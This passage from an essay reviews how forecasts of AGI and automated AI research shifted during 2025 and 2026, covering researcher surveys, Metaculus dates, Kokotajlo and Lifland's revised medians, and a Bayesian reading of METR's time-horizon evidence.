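Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near. The same knowledge and incentives may influence their staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers might know more, or people who expect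 explosive growth might be more likely to join such companies.

Academic surveys have other weaknesses. About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, considers the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

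### The swing of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people to expect AGI sooner. Altman announced that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Expectations then reversed, and 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025.

The charity's explanation is that training on mathematics and code had not, as hoped, taught models to book a flight or organise an event, and that longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both looked too expensive to scale up much further. The first *AI 2027* forecasting model had also left out the tendency of improvements to become harder to find, and correcting this delayed its dates by one to two years.

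Only some of these reasons have held up. The correction to the model was sound, and AI is still worse at messy work than at checkable tasks. The argument about cost has held up poorly, because later models completed longer tasks at about the same fraction of the cost of human labor. Measured progress had not slowed either, so the trend gave no reason to add two and a half years. 80,000 Hours pointed out at the time that GPT-5 was on the faster ECI trend that began in 2024, and that companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

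Opinion then changed again, and faster. The table shows the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November both said that even the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The new dates also reached readers of the military news site Defense One, where Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as early as the next year.

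The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its views much less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had good evidence for the April change, though not all of it was new. They cited the long time horizons of recent models, the rapid growth of revenue from coding agents, and METR's estimate that time horizons were doubling faster than before. Part of the change in METR's estimate came from its new collection of tasks rather than from better AI.

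The November change is harder to judge. Suppose a forecaster had given automated research a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, and METR's result had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if it did and a 4 per cent chance if it did not. Seeing the result should raise the forecast to 76 per cent. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, and its figure for all developers together was lower. If measurement error meant that the result had a 25 per cent chance of appearing even if automated research did not arrive in 2027, the forecast should rise only to 33 per cent.

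Forecasters were therefore justified in moving their dates earlier, but treating 2027 as the expected year requires a lot of confidence in one measurement. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying their research was speeding up. METR could reduce the uncertainty by repeating its study at another company, because a similar result there would be much harder to attribute to Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.
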